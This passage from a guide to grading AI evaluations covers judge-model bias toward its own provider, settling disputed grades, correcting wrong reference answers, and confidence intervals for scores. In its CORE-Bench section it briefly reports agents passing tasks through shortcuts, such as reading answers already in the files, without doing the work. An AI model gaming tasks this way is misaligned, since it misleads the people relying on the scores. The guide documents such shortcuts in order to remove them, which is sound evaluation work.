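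The form of the verdict may also matter. A ranking forces the judge to separate nearly equal answers, so a slight preference can move an answer past several others, while the same preference may not change a score on a five-point scale. For each response they graded, CAREBench's judges also had a specific policy and four human-labelled examples, which left less room for such a preference than a request to rank overall quality.

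These explanations are plausible but untested, because no study changed one of these features while holding the others constant. A team therefore has to measure its judge's preference on its own task.

### The case for using the provider's own judge

The best argument for a same-provider judge is that it may be the most capable one available. CAREBench gave Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight in the combination of judges that agreed best with human labels. A weak outside judge might remove a small bias but make many mistakes. However, Yang, Hu and colleagues found that more capable models often show just as much self-preference, or even more. A team can use the strongest judge and still measure how it treats its own provider's models.

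Confidentiality is another reason to use a judge from the same provider. A company may not want to send the responses of an unreleased model, or questions about making weapons, to a competitor's servers. It can avoid this by running an open model from another provider on its own computers, as Awuni and colleagues did with all their judges. That judge may be less capable, so its verdicts would serve better as a check than as the basis for the headline score.

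Cost is a weaker argument. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid a total of $77.81 for two commercial judges to score 2,000 responses, and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that rate, two outside judges could grade the 600 responses in the invented evaluation for about $23. Long responses or judges that reason at length would cost more, but few companies that can afford to train a model would find the price prohibitive.

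A judge has less opportunity to favour a model from its own provider when the criteria are objective. If the reference answer is 18 and the response ends with "eighteen dollars", any competent judge should pass it. A same-provider judge is easiest to defend for items like this, where another person can quickly confirm the verdict. Criteria that only look objective are less safe. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even when judges answered yes-or-no questions from fully objective rubrics.

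A same-provider judge is reasonable for a company's internal development and for grading short answers against a clear reference. It shouldn't be the only judge in a published comparison with competitors, particularly when the verdict depends on style or overall quality.

### What CAREBench discloses

CAREBench is a good example of how to report a judge that shares a provider with a tested model. Its designers work mainly at Handshake AI rather than at the companies whose models they tested, so they had no model of their own to promote. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 70% of each grade, and the two models with the lowest failure rates were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (2.3%) and Opus 4.6 itself (7.0%).

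Krishna-Kumar and colleagues publish the three judges' names, temperature, prompt and weights, and the threshold for failing a response. They report the models' failure rates under each judge alone, under an equally weighted average of all three, and under two combinations without Opus. Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate when its own vote was excluded, which is stronger evidence of the panel's fairness than a general assurance. Kappa was 0.55 between the panel and human labels, and 0.52 between two parents who graded the same responses.

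The analysis of favour left out two of the seven tested models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which were the only two that shared a provider with a judge without being that judge. The "same family" effect therefore measures self-preference, and readers can't tell how Opus treats other Claude models, including the one that came first. The paper also describes the human labels as "held out" but says that the designers chose the weights and threshold to maximise agreement with human labels. If those are the same labels, 0.55 is probably somewhat too high.

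### Remedies and their limits

Using an *outside judge*, one from a provider with no model in the comparison, removes self-preference and the most obvious form of family preference. It doesn't remove shared blind spots, and preference leakage is still possible if any tested model learned from the judge's outputs. Such a judge can be hard to find when the comparison includes every major provider.

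A *provider-balanced panel* gives each provider the same number of judges. This reduces the effect of each judge's bias but doesn't cancel it, because some judges favour themselves much more than others. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's vote on itself puts Sonnet ahead, with about 4.5 to Sol's 4.7. Excluding these votes is an easy improvement, although votes from other models in the same family remain. A small company with no judge on the panel is at a disadvantage either way, because its model gets no votes from a related judge.

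Koyama and colleagues built a panel of five models and fitted the weights to human ratings. On their standardised scale, the 12 individual judges' preferences for their own captions ranged from 0.86 to 3.03, while the panel's preferences for the same models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. The panel reduced the bias with no clear gain or loss in accuracy, since its agreement with people was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one set of captions and slightly lower on another. However, fitting the weights took thousands of human ratings. Panels also provide fewer independent opinions than they have members, because the members' errors are correlated.

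A *crossed design* has every judge grade every model, which makes it possible to calculate the lift. A small version works for ordinary accuracy scores too. Suppose the judge in the invented evaluation shares a provider with the tested model. The team adds a judge from a second provider and a rival model from a third, and both judges grade 600 responses from each model:

| | Same-provider judge | Outside judge | Difference |
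|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 71.5% | 69.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rival model | 67.0% | 66.5% | 0.5 points |

The same-provider judge scores the rival 0.5 points higher than the outside judge does, so that part of the difference is general leniency. The remaining 2.0 points, or 12 responses, are extra credit for the tested model. The same-provider judge may favour that model, or the outside judge may be rejecting good answers in a style it doesn't handle well. The team can read the responses on which the judges disagree to find out. A crossed design can't detect a preference or mistake that all the judges share, and a comparison with only one rival provides limited evidence.

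A *human anchor* is a sample of responses labelled by people, which can expose mistakes that every judge makes. The 200 labelled responses in the invented evaluation all come from the tested model, so the judge's error rates include any favour towards that model but don't show how often it would misjudge a rival's responses. If people also labelled some of the rival's responses and found that the judge passed 20% of the tested model's wrong answers but only 10% of the rival's, the comparison would be unfair. This would be true whether the judge favoured the tested model or the rival's mistakes were just easier to spot.

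Changing the judge's instructions may reduce self-preference, but not enough to replace these checks. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose between two answers on each of five criteria, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% compared with scoring each answer separately, leaving about two thirds of it.

None of this solves the conflict of interest, because a company using an outside judge can still choose the one that scores its model highest. It should therefore name its judges before the run, publish the score from each, and preferably let somebody else do the grading. Publishing every judge's score is useful even when nobody has a stake in the result. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with their balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism doesn't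 explain all of that disagreement, since judges also differ for other reasons, but a reader who saw only one panel's results couldn't tell how much they depended on the choice of panel.

### What to disclose with the score

Readers need to know about every connection between the judge and the tested model, including connections that the evaluators consider harmless. If the invented evaluation used the two judges above, its disclosure might look like this:

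| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who provides the tested model and the judges? | Company A provides the tested model and the main judge; company B provides the second judge |
| Did either judge help to make the tested model's training data? | Main judge: yes, it wrote some of the practice answers. Second judge: not known |
| Did a model write the questions, rubric or reference answers? | No |
| Who chose the judges, and when? | Company A's evaluation team, before the run |
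| Who ran the grading and paid for it? | Company A |
| Could the judges see which model wrote a response? | No, but they may have recognised its style |
| What is the score under each judge? | 71.5% with the main judge, 69.0% with the second |
| How much did the main judge favour the tested model? | 2.0 points, measured against one rival |
| What did people check? | 200 responses from the tested model, none from the rival |

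Some of these questions are hard to answer. A company may not know whether its training data contains text that another company's model wrote, especially if the data came from the internet. "Not known" is an acceptable entry and more useful than leaving the question out.

Most readers will never open the full record, so the most important facts should appear wherever the score does. For the invented evaluation, one line would be enough: "71.5%, graded by a model from the same company; 69.0% with an outside judge."

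## Settling disputed grades and wrong reference answers

However carefully a team chooses its graders and judge models, they will disagree about some responses. In the invented evaluation, the graders of the labelled sample both passed 130 of the 200 responses and disagreed about 20. The share marked correct depends on how the team settles those 20:

| Rule | Responses marked correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
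| Pass a response only if both graders passed it | 130 | 65% |
| Ask a third person, who passes ten of the 20 | 140 | 70% |
| Pass a response if either grader passed it | 150 | 75% |

The rule for settling disputed grades can by itself change the score by ten points. A strict rule, which marks disputed responses incorrect, makes sense if a wrong pass would be dangerous, for example in advice about drug doses. A lenient rule, which marks them correct, makes sense if the graders tend to overlook valid answers. The team should choose the rule and the metric before the run. The rule also affects the judge model's measured accuracy. If the team labelled all 20 disputed responses incorrect, every one that the judge had passed would count as a mistake by the judge.

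### A procedure for disputes

The team first decides what triggers a review. Disagreement between graders is the obvious trigger. Other useful triggers are a "cannot judge" verdict and disagreement between two automatic scoring methods. When Berriche and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 of their judge model's decisions, they found no errors. They then checked 120 decisions from two groups where they expected errors: responses the judge had marked as containing no answer, and responses where its verdict differed from a pattern parser's. The judge was wrong on seven of these. In some cases it credited an answer the evaluated model had never settled on, and in others it missed an answer the model had given.

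The reviewers should also read a random sample of undisputed verdicts, since two graders can make the same mistake. If the reviewers can't tell which responses are disputed, they won't judge those by a different standard.

The person who settles a dispute should know the subject, have no stake in the result and not be one of the original graders. She needs the question, the full response, the rubric, the reference answer and any sources the graders used. She shouldn't see the model's name or the effect of her decision on the score. Ideally, she gives a verdict before reading the graders' reasons, then says whether those reasons change her mind.

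Having a third person grade the answer is the cheapest way to settle a dispute between two graders, but one careless reading can then decide the verdict. A majority vote by a panel costs more but is less exposed to one person's mistakes. Discussion works well when one grader has missed a fact that the other can point to, though the more confident grader may win just by being confident. *PaperRepro* (2026), a study of AI systems that check whether social science results can be reproduced, reports that three experienced programmers reviewed every suspected fault in its benchmark separately and then settled their disagreements as a group.

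Some disputes have no right answer. For these, Guerdan and colleagues suggest using the share of graders who choose each label and setting a cutoff. They treat the choice of cutoff as a policy decision. The shop that receives the kettle complaint might block any reply that at least 30% of graders consider rude, even if most graders would let it through.

However a dispute is settled, the reviewer should write down a reason that another person could apply to a different response, such as "The response states its final answer before the extra remark, so the remark doesn't count." A note like "Correct on reflection" is too vague to apply elsewhere. If the reason introduces a new rule, the team has to apply it to the stored responses of every model, including responses that nobody disputed.

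### Reviewing only the failures

A developer whose model scores lower than expected will naturally read the failures first and find that some are grading mistakes. If nobody reads the passes as well, correcting these mistakes can only raise the score.

In the labelled sample, the judge passed 145 of the 200 responses. Its mistakes were seven false failures and 12 false passes:

| Stage of the review | Responses marked correct | Score |
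|---|---|---|
| The judge's original verdicts | 145 | 72.5% |
| After correcting the seven false failures | 152 | 76.0% |
| After also correcting the 12 false passes | 140 | 70.0% |

The original score was 2.5 points too high. Reviewing the failures corrected seven answers that had been wrongly failed, but left the score 6.0 points too high. Those wrong failures had partly offset the false passes, all of which stay in the total even when the review of failures is perfect.

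Reading all 145 passes takes longer than reading the 55 failures, but a random sample gives a good idea of how many passes are false. If the team read 50, it would expect to find about four false ones. That suggests roughly 12 among all 145, enough to show that the 76.0% is too high. If the sample turned up many more, the team would have to read the rest.

### How CORE-Bench went from 78% to 95%

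Manual regrading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, from 78% to 95%. A new software framework, Claude Code, had already raised it from 42% to 78%. Anthropic's account of the rise didn't separate the two effects. The breakdown comes from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the benchmark.

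Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had reported the grading errors. The benchmark's team then spent three days checking the responses by hand. They marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. Some of the eight answers had been marked wrong over tiny rounding differences, and others because the question was ambiguous. The team had not noticed these faults when they built the benchmark because the best systems then scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to trigger them.

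The published counts don't fully determine the new score. Opus 4.5 originally passed 35 of 45 tasks. Adding eight passes and removing one failed task would make 43 of 44, or 97.7%, but the benchmark's leaderboard lists 95.5%, or 42 of 44. The figures fit if the removed task had counted as a pass, or if one of the eight had already been counted as a pass. A list of the nine tasks with their old and new verdicts would have shown which explanation was right.

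The post describes no review of the passes. The same group examined them later in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They used language models to search the logs of both passes and failures for signs of trouble, and then people read every failure and every flagged case. Of the 45 original tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 had shortcuts that let an agent find the answer without doing the work; four had both. In one question, an agent could guess the label of the blue line in a plot from the plotting software's default order of colours. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports both kinds of fault in the easier versions of CORE-Bench too, where answers were often in the plotting code and many questions didn't state the required format.

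Some of Opus 4.5's passes in December may therefore have been undeserved. The same model and framework scored 89.7% on the corrected benchmark, down from 95.5%. The drop doesn't measure how many passes were undeserved, because ten of the corrected benchmark's 39 tasks were new.

Nadgir and colleagues used a clear rule to decide what to change. If an agent followed the right process and calculated the right result but was still marked as failing, they corrected the question or the grading. If it passed by using a result already in the files, they removed the task for everyone instead of failing that one response. If it made a real mistake, they let the failure stand. They also published the code, data, logs and a table of the questions for which they now accept several answers.

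### Wrong reference answers

Sometimes graders apply the rubric properly but the reference answer is wrong. One question in the security benchmark RedSage-Bench asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The reference answer is 60 bytes, so a model that gives the correct answer, 52, loses a point.

With tens of thousands of questions, nobody can check every answer by hand, so Berriche and colleagues used the tested models as a filter. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. This flagged 1,140 of the 48,662 questions in their eight benchmarks. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them with a search tool limited to authoritative sources such as official vulnerability databases:

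| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| The reference answer was right (false alarm) | 653 |
| The reference answer was wrong and the models' answer right | 238 |
| Both were wrong | 16 |
| The sources didn't settle it | 91 |

The 238 confirmed errors are 23.8% of the questions checked, but this isn't the benchmarks' error rate because the filter selected questions that were likely to have errors. They are about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but the true error rate could be higher because nobody checked the questions the filter passed over, and the filter can't detect a wrong reference answer that most models agree with. Estimating the error rate would require checking a random sample of all the questions.

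The false alarms show why the models' majority answer should not automatically replace the reference. If the team had made that replacement in every flagged case, it would have corrected 238 wrong references but introduced errors into 653 correct ones. The filter is also one-sided, like a review of failures. Each of the 238 corrections helps the models that chose the majority answer, but the filter misses errors in the key that give models undeserved points.

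GPT-5.4 was one of the ten tested models, so it sometimes checked an answer it had helped to flag. The requirement to cite a source limits this problem, and so does a human check. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions, settled their disagreements and upheld 46. Two of the other four were mistakes by GPT-5.4, and the cited evidence couldn't resolve the remaining two.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields. Outside experts assessed each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for items that looked fixable, and the internal experts chose between or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible. This produced 1,143 revised items.

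The other 689 items, more than a quarter of the exam, remained uncertain. Zhai and colleagues kept them in a separate set and labeled each with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it. This is better than deleting them or guessing, because a later specialist can continue the reviewers' work.

Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam. As expected, the gain was larger, at 30 to 40 points, on items whose original question or answer had been wrong. But the models' attempts were part of the evidence for deciding which items needed repair, so errors that lowered scores may have been more likely to be found than errors that raised them. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and benefits from higher scores. Others can use the expert reviews and published revision notes to check whether the changes were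 justified.

A corrected reference answer needs only re-scoring. A corrected question needs new responses, since the stored ones answer the old wording.

### When the model is right and the expert wrong

Experts' answers become harder to rely on as models approach or exceed the experts' ability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a leading specialist up to about a day. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex software, got 49 right.

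Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They rechecked those answers and consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems. Once the physicists had corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, all of those answers were right. With only 50 problems, each correction raised the score by two percentage points.

A review that starts from a model's apparent mistakes is usually one-sided, because it misses errors that were marked correct. This is less of a problem here because the answers are long decimals or sequences of whole numbers, so a wrong answer would hardly ever match a wrong reference by luck. By comparison, a guess on a four-option multiple-choice question matches a wrong key a quarter of the time. A physicist and an agent could still get the same wrong number by using the same faulty formula from the literature,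 and a review of failures wouldn't find that.

After the final runs, an automated analysis found another fault in two of the problems. They didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was valid. The researchers widened the grading key to allow the choices they had seen in their runs. This is fair to the five agents they tested, but a future agent might make a valid choice that none of those five made, and a grader working from the key would mark it wrong. A key that states which conventions are acceptable would be more reliable than a list of the answers seen so far.

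### Applying a correction to every model

Suppose the team in the invented evaluation finds a wrong reference answer. The tested model answered correctly but lost the point, while the rival gained a point by matching the wrong reference. Rescoring both models against the corrected answer changes the gap between them by two items, or a third of a percentage point. Rescoring only the tested model changes the gap by one item and leaves the rival with a point it didn't earn.

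Regrading only some systems can make comparisons misleading. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists Opus 4.5 with Claude Code at 77.78%, with "95.5% w/ manual validation" beneath. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same framework has only its automatic score, 62.22%. The same strict grading may have lowered Sonnet's score too, so it is fairer to compare the two automatic scores, which readers can do because the page keeps Opus's original figure.

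*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) also applied its corrections to a second system. Agents in this benchmark build data pipelines, and faults in both its comparison rules and its reference data had caused correct work to fail. For one agent, SWE-Agent, one kind of correction alone gained 15 of the 203 outputs and the other alone gained four. Together they gained 20, because one output needed both, and raised the score from 22.66% to 32.51%. The other agent started from a different score but also ended at 32.51%, so the corrections removed the difference between the two.

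The second agent's improvement is weak evidence that the errors were genuine, though the paper treats it as confirmation. Both kinds of correction remove reasons to fail an output, and a rule that had become too lenient would also raise every agent's score. Reading a sample of the newly passed outputs would be a better test.

A change that requires only re-scoring is easy to apply to every model, but one that requires the models to do the tasks again can be expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which updated estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat, and moved to different evaluation software. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier results. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of uncertainty, which is reassuring about the old estimates for the other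 19, but a close comparison should use only models measured on the same version.

### Appeals from developers

Model developers often find grading errors before anyone else, because they have the logs and a strong reason to read them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a programming task whose tests require a function named "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail. In 18.8% of the tasks OpenAI audited, the tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later examined it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

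Anyone can check a complaint like the one about "get_annotation" by reading the task and its tests, so it deserves attention whoever makes it. But developers have little reason to report undeserved passes, such as when their model found the answer in a file. Large companies also have the resources to read thousands of responses, while a university group may never appeal.

An evaluator can reduce these problems with a few rules:

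- Anyone may appeal, including a rival who thinks that a pass was undeserved.
- The appeal must name the item and give evidence that the reviewer can check.
- The reviewer reads every model's response to that item, without names.
- For each failure that a developer appeals, the reviewer also reads a randomly chosen pass by the same model.
- Appeals close on a date fixed in advance, and later corrections go into the next version.
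- The evaluator publishes rejected appeals as well as successful ones.

The random passes matter most because they make bulk appeals riskier. A developer that disputes 50 failures also exposes 50 passes to review. This may discourage a few honest appeals, but a developer with good evidence risks little by appealing only its strongest cases.

### Keeping both verdicts

After a review, the log should show both the original and the final verdict. For response 137 in the labelled sample, which G2 had failed for giving a week's takings, the entry might look like this:

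| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response | Labelled sample, number 137 |
| Original verdicts | G1: correct; G2: incorrect |
| Reason for review | The graders disagreed |
| Final verdict | Correct |
| Decided by | G3, who saw neither the model's name nor the earlier verdicts |
| Written reason | "It gives $18 as the final answer. The weekly figure is an extra remark." |
| Change to the rubric or reference answer | None |
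| Other responses affected | None |

When the team changes a rubric or reference answer, the entry should give the old and new wording, the new version number and every model whose score changed. Even a short list is useful, such as the one in *PaperRepro*, which reports 13 corrections to its benchmark by item number and type. Six items lost a part that the available files didn't support, three had labels that covered the wrong results, and four had mistaken labels.

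The team should then publish the original score, the final score and the number of changes in each direction. For the judge's verdicts on the labelled sample, that would be "72.5% before review, 70.0% after; seven failures became passes and 12 passes became failures". If no passes had become failures, readers would want to know whether anyone had reviewed the passes.

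## Calculating the uncertainty of the score

The invented evaluation has a score of 71.5%, or 429 correct out of 600. With 600 other questions of the same kind, or a judge that made fewer mistakes, the score would probably have been different. A *confidence interval* is a range around the score that shows how large such differences could be. Most evaluators don't publish one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

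### These items, or all items like them?

The team has to decide what it is estimating before it calculates an interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the items that could have been in the set. A company that reruns the same questions after every software update may care only about benchmark accuracy, but a customer who wants to know how the model will handle her own questions needs generalized accuracy.

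The score is much the same for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from sampling the items. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's overview of the report. Estimating generalized accuracy also requires the often doubtful assumption that the items resemble a random draw from the wider population. If the designers kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, no formula can convert the score into an estimate of accuracy on ordinary questions.

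Four kinds of error can affect the score, and each has a different remedy:

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The choice of items | More items |
| Chance in the model's responses | More attempts at each item |
| The judge's mistakes | A better judge, or human labels to correct for them |
| Mistakes in the human labels | Better graders and adjudication |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first two data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total noise. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

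### The basic interval

For a score p on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the invented evaluation, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.715 × 0.285/600), or 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 67.9% to 75.1%. If the team kept drawing new sets of 600 items and calculating an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the generalized accuracy as this judge measures it. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items.

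The formula treats the scores from repeated samples as following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that the formula's intervals are suitable for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually much too narrow for small, specialised ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of the 50 physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. The formula gives 98% ± 3.9 points, an interval that extends to an impossible 101.9%. If all 50 answers had been correct, the interval's half-width would have been zero.

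The *Wilson interval* avoids both faults. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6% for a score of 49 out of 50, and from 92.9% to 100% for 50 out of 50. For 429 out of 600, its limits are within 0.2 percentage points of those from the basic normal-approximation formula, so the choice between them hardly matters in that case.

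Arawjo compared many methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. He advises against the popular *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the team's own items and measures how much the score varies. With so few items, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. One test used eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets and drew 20 tickets at a time from a set of 120. The common "percentile" bootstrap's intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

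A better formula can't make up for a small sample. In the same test, choosing the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets would have missed the best one 43% of the time. Arawjo's recommended method seldom leads to a false claim, but it ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

Items may also come in groups, such as four questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the four questions provide less information than four unrelated ones. If every group has g items and the correlation between results within a group is r, the variance grows by a factor of

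1 + (g − 1)r

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The half-width is multiplied by the square root of this factor, which widens it from 3.6 to 5.0 points. The 600 items give the same precision as about 316 independent items. At a correlation of 1, they would give the precision of 150, the number of groups. Precision therefore depends on the number of sources as well as the number of items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this to planning new evaluations from earlier results.

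Teams rarely know the correlation, and groups often differ in size. They can instead subtract the average score from each item's result, add up these deviations within each group, square each group's total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items, n. This gives the *standard error*, which they multiply by 1.96. This method needs a few dozen groups to be reliable.

### Repeated runs and mixed models

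Asking the model each question several times reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Let B be the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance within an item, from one attempt to the next. With K attempts at each of n items, the variance of the mean score is

(B + W/K)/n for generalized accuracy, and (W/K)/n for benchmark accuracy

Suppose a third of the total variance in the invented evaluation were within items. The half-widths, leaving out the judge's errors, would be:

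| Attempts per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.9 points | 0 |

For generalized accuracy, most of the possible gain comes from the first few repeats, and after that the money is better spent on new items. Treating 600 items with five attempts each as 3,000 independent results would give a half-width of 1.6 points, when the correct figure is 3.1.

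The invented evaluation has only one response per item, so the team can't separate B from W. It can still use 3.6 points as the uncertainty for generalized accuracy, but that figure is too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST finds this error in the common practice of applying the simple formula regardless of which accuracy is being estimated.

Keller and colleagues also recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the ability of every tested model and the difficulty of every item together. In a simple version,

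log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

where P is the chance of a correct answer, and the item difficulties follow a bell curve whose width the software estimates from the data. Because all the models' results help to estimate each item's difficulty, the intervals can be narrower. NIST tried this with 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, with similar scores. The price is extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, though the team can check some of them against the data.

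The other results of this analysis may be as useful as the narrower interval. NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. It also compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of data, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent between attempts, but their performance varied less between questions. An evaluator with money for more tests would therefore do better to add questions to the table task and attempts to the fallacy task.

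### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The intervals so far accept every verdict as correct. But on the labelled sample, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so it fails one right answer in 20 and passes one wrong answer in five. If θ (theta) is the true share of correct responses, the share that the judge passes will on average be

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

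This judge's errors cancel out only when θ is 80%. The judge overstates a model's accuracy when θ is lower and understates it when θ is higher. A model that is right 40% of the time would score 50%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%, so the judge also makes models' accuracies look closer together than they are.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

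*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it for medical screening tests. In the invented evaluation, the formula gives (0.715 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.515/0.75, or 68.7%.

The three numbers on the right are all estimates, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in each. Call the denominator J. A small error in p changes θ by 1/J times as much, an error in specificity by (1 − θ)/J, and an error in sensitivity by −θ/J. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of the estimate it belongs to and adding them up gives

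variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁]/J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the labelled sample, here 60 and 140. Adding the terms is valid because the labelled sample is independent of the 600 scored responses. The half-width comes to 7.2 points, twice that of the uncorrected score. The 600 verdicts account for 45% of the variance, the 60 incorrect labelled responses for 34% and the 140 correct ones for 21%.

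When the labelled sample is small, the paper recommends a more cautious version. This version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, makes a similar adjustment to p, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. In this case, it changes the interval from 61.5–75.9% to 60.8–75.7%.

The paper also suggests labelling more of the kind of response that contributes most to the uncertainty. By its rule, the ideal split of the 200 labels would be about 90 incorrect responses and 110 correct ones. That would narrow the interval only from 7.2 points to 7.0, too little to justify the effort here. The rule could help more when almost all the responses are correct, so that a random sample would contain few incorrect ones.

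### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same data but adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled sample to the judge's average score on the 600 responses. In the labelled sample, people passed 7 responses that the judge had failed and failed 12 that it had passed, so the average difference is (7 − 12)/200, or −2.5 percentage points. The estimate is 71.5 − 2.5 = 69.0%.

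The variance has two parts, one from each sample:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the human-minus-judge differences)/m

Here m is the number of labelled responses, 200. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and 181 of the 200 are 0, so their variance is only 19/200 − 0.025², or about 0.094. The half-width is 5.6 points.

The team could also ignore the judge and use the human labels alone. People marked 140 of the 200 responses correct, which gives a score of 70.0% with a half-width of 6.4 points. Prediction-powered inference gives a narrower interval because the differences between the human and judge labels vary less than the human labels do. They vary less because people disagree with the judge much less often than the model gets an answer wrong.

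A tuned version called PPI++ adjusts the judge's weight. It adds λ (lambda) times the difference between the judge's averages on the two samples to the human average. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the same as ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value in the invented case is about 0.59, which gives 70.0% + 0.59 × (71.5% − 72.5%) = 69.4%, with a half-width of 4.7 points.

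| Method | Estimate | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 71.5% | 3.6 points, leaving out judge error |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 6.4 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 68.7% | 7.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69.0% | 5.6 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 69.4% | 4.7 points |

All the corrected intervals include 71.5%, and the difference between the judge and people is 2.5 points, plus or minus 4.3, so the data don't prove that the judge is too lenient overall. Even so, the narrow interval of 3.6 points isn't justified, because the team doesn't know that the judge's errors cancel out.

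Arawjo gives a formula for how much the judge's verdicts add to the human labels:

effective labels = m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between judge and human verdicts, and N is the number of responses the judge scored, whether or not a human also labelled them. In the invented case, ρ² is 0.59 and N is 800, so the 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 360 human labels alone. Arawjo advises a ρ² of at least 0.4 and says that a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using.

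The team should label at least 30 randomly drawn responses per tested model. If the judge model and the human graders agree on all 30, prediction-powered inference will treat the judge as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding an imaginary error in each direction and disclosing it. The team should also fix the number of labels in advance, because the ordinary formulas for the interval are invalid if labeling stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, according to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which develops a method that allows checking during labeling.

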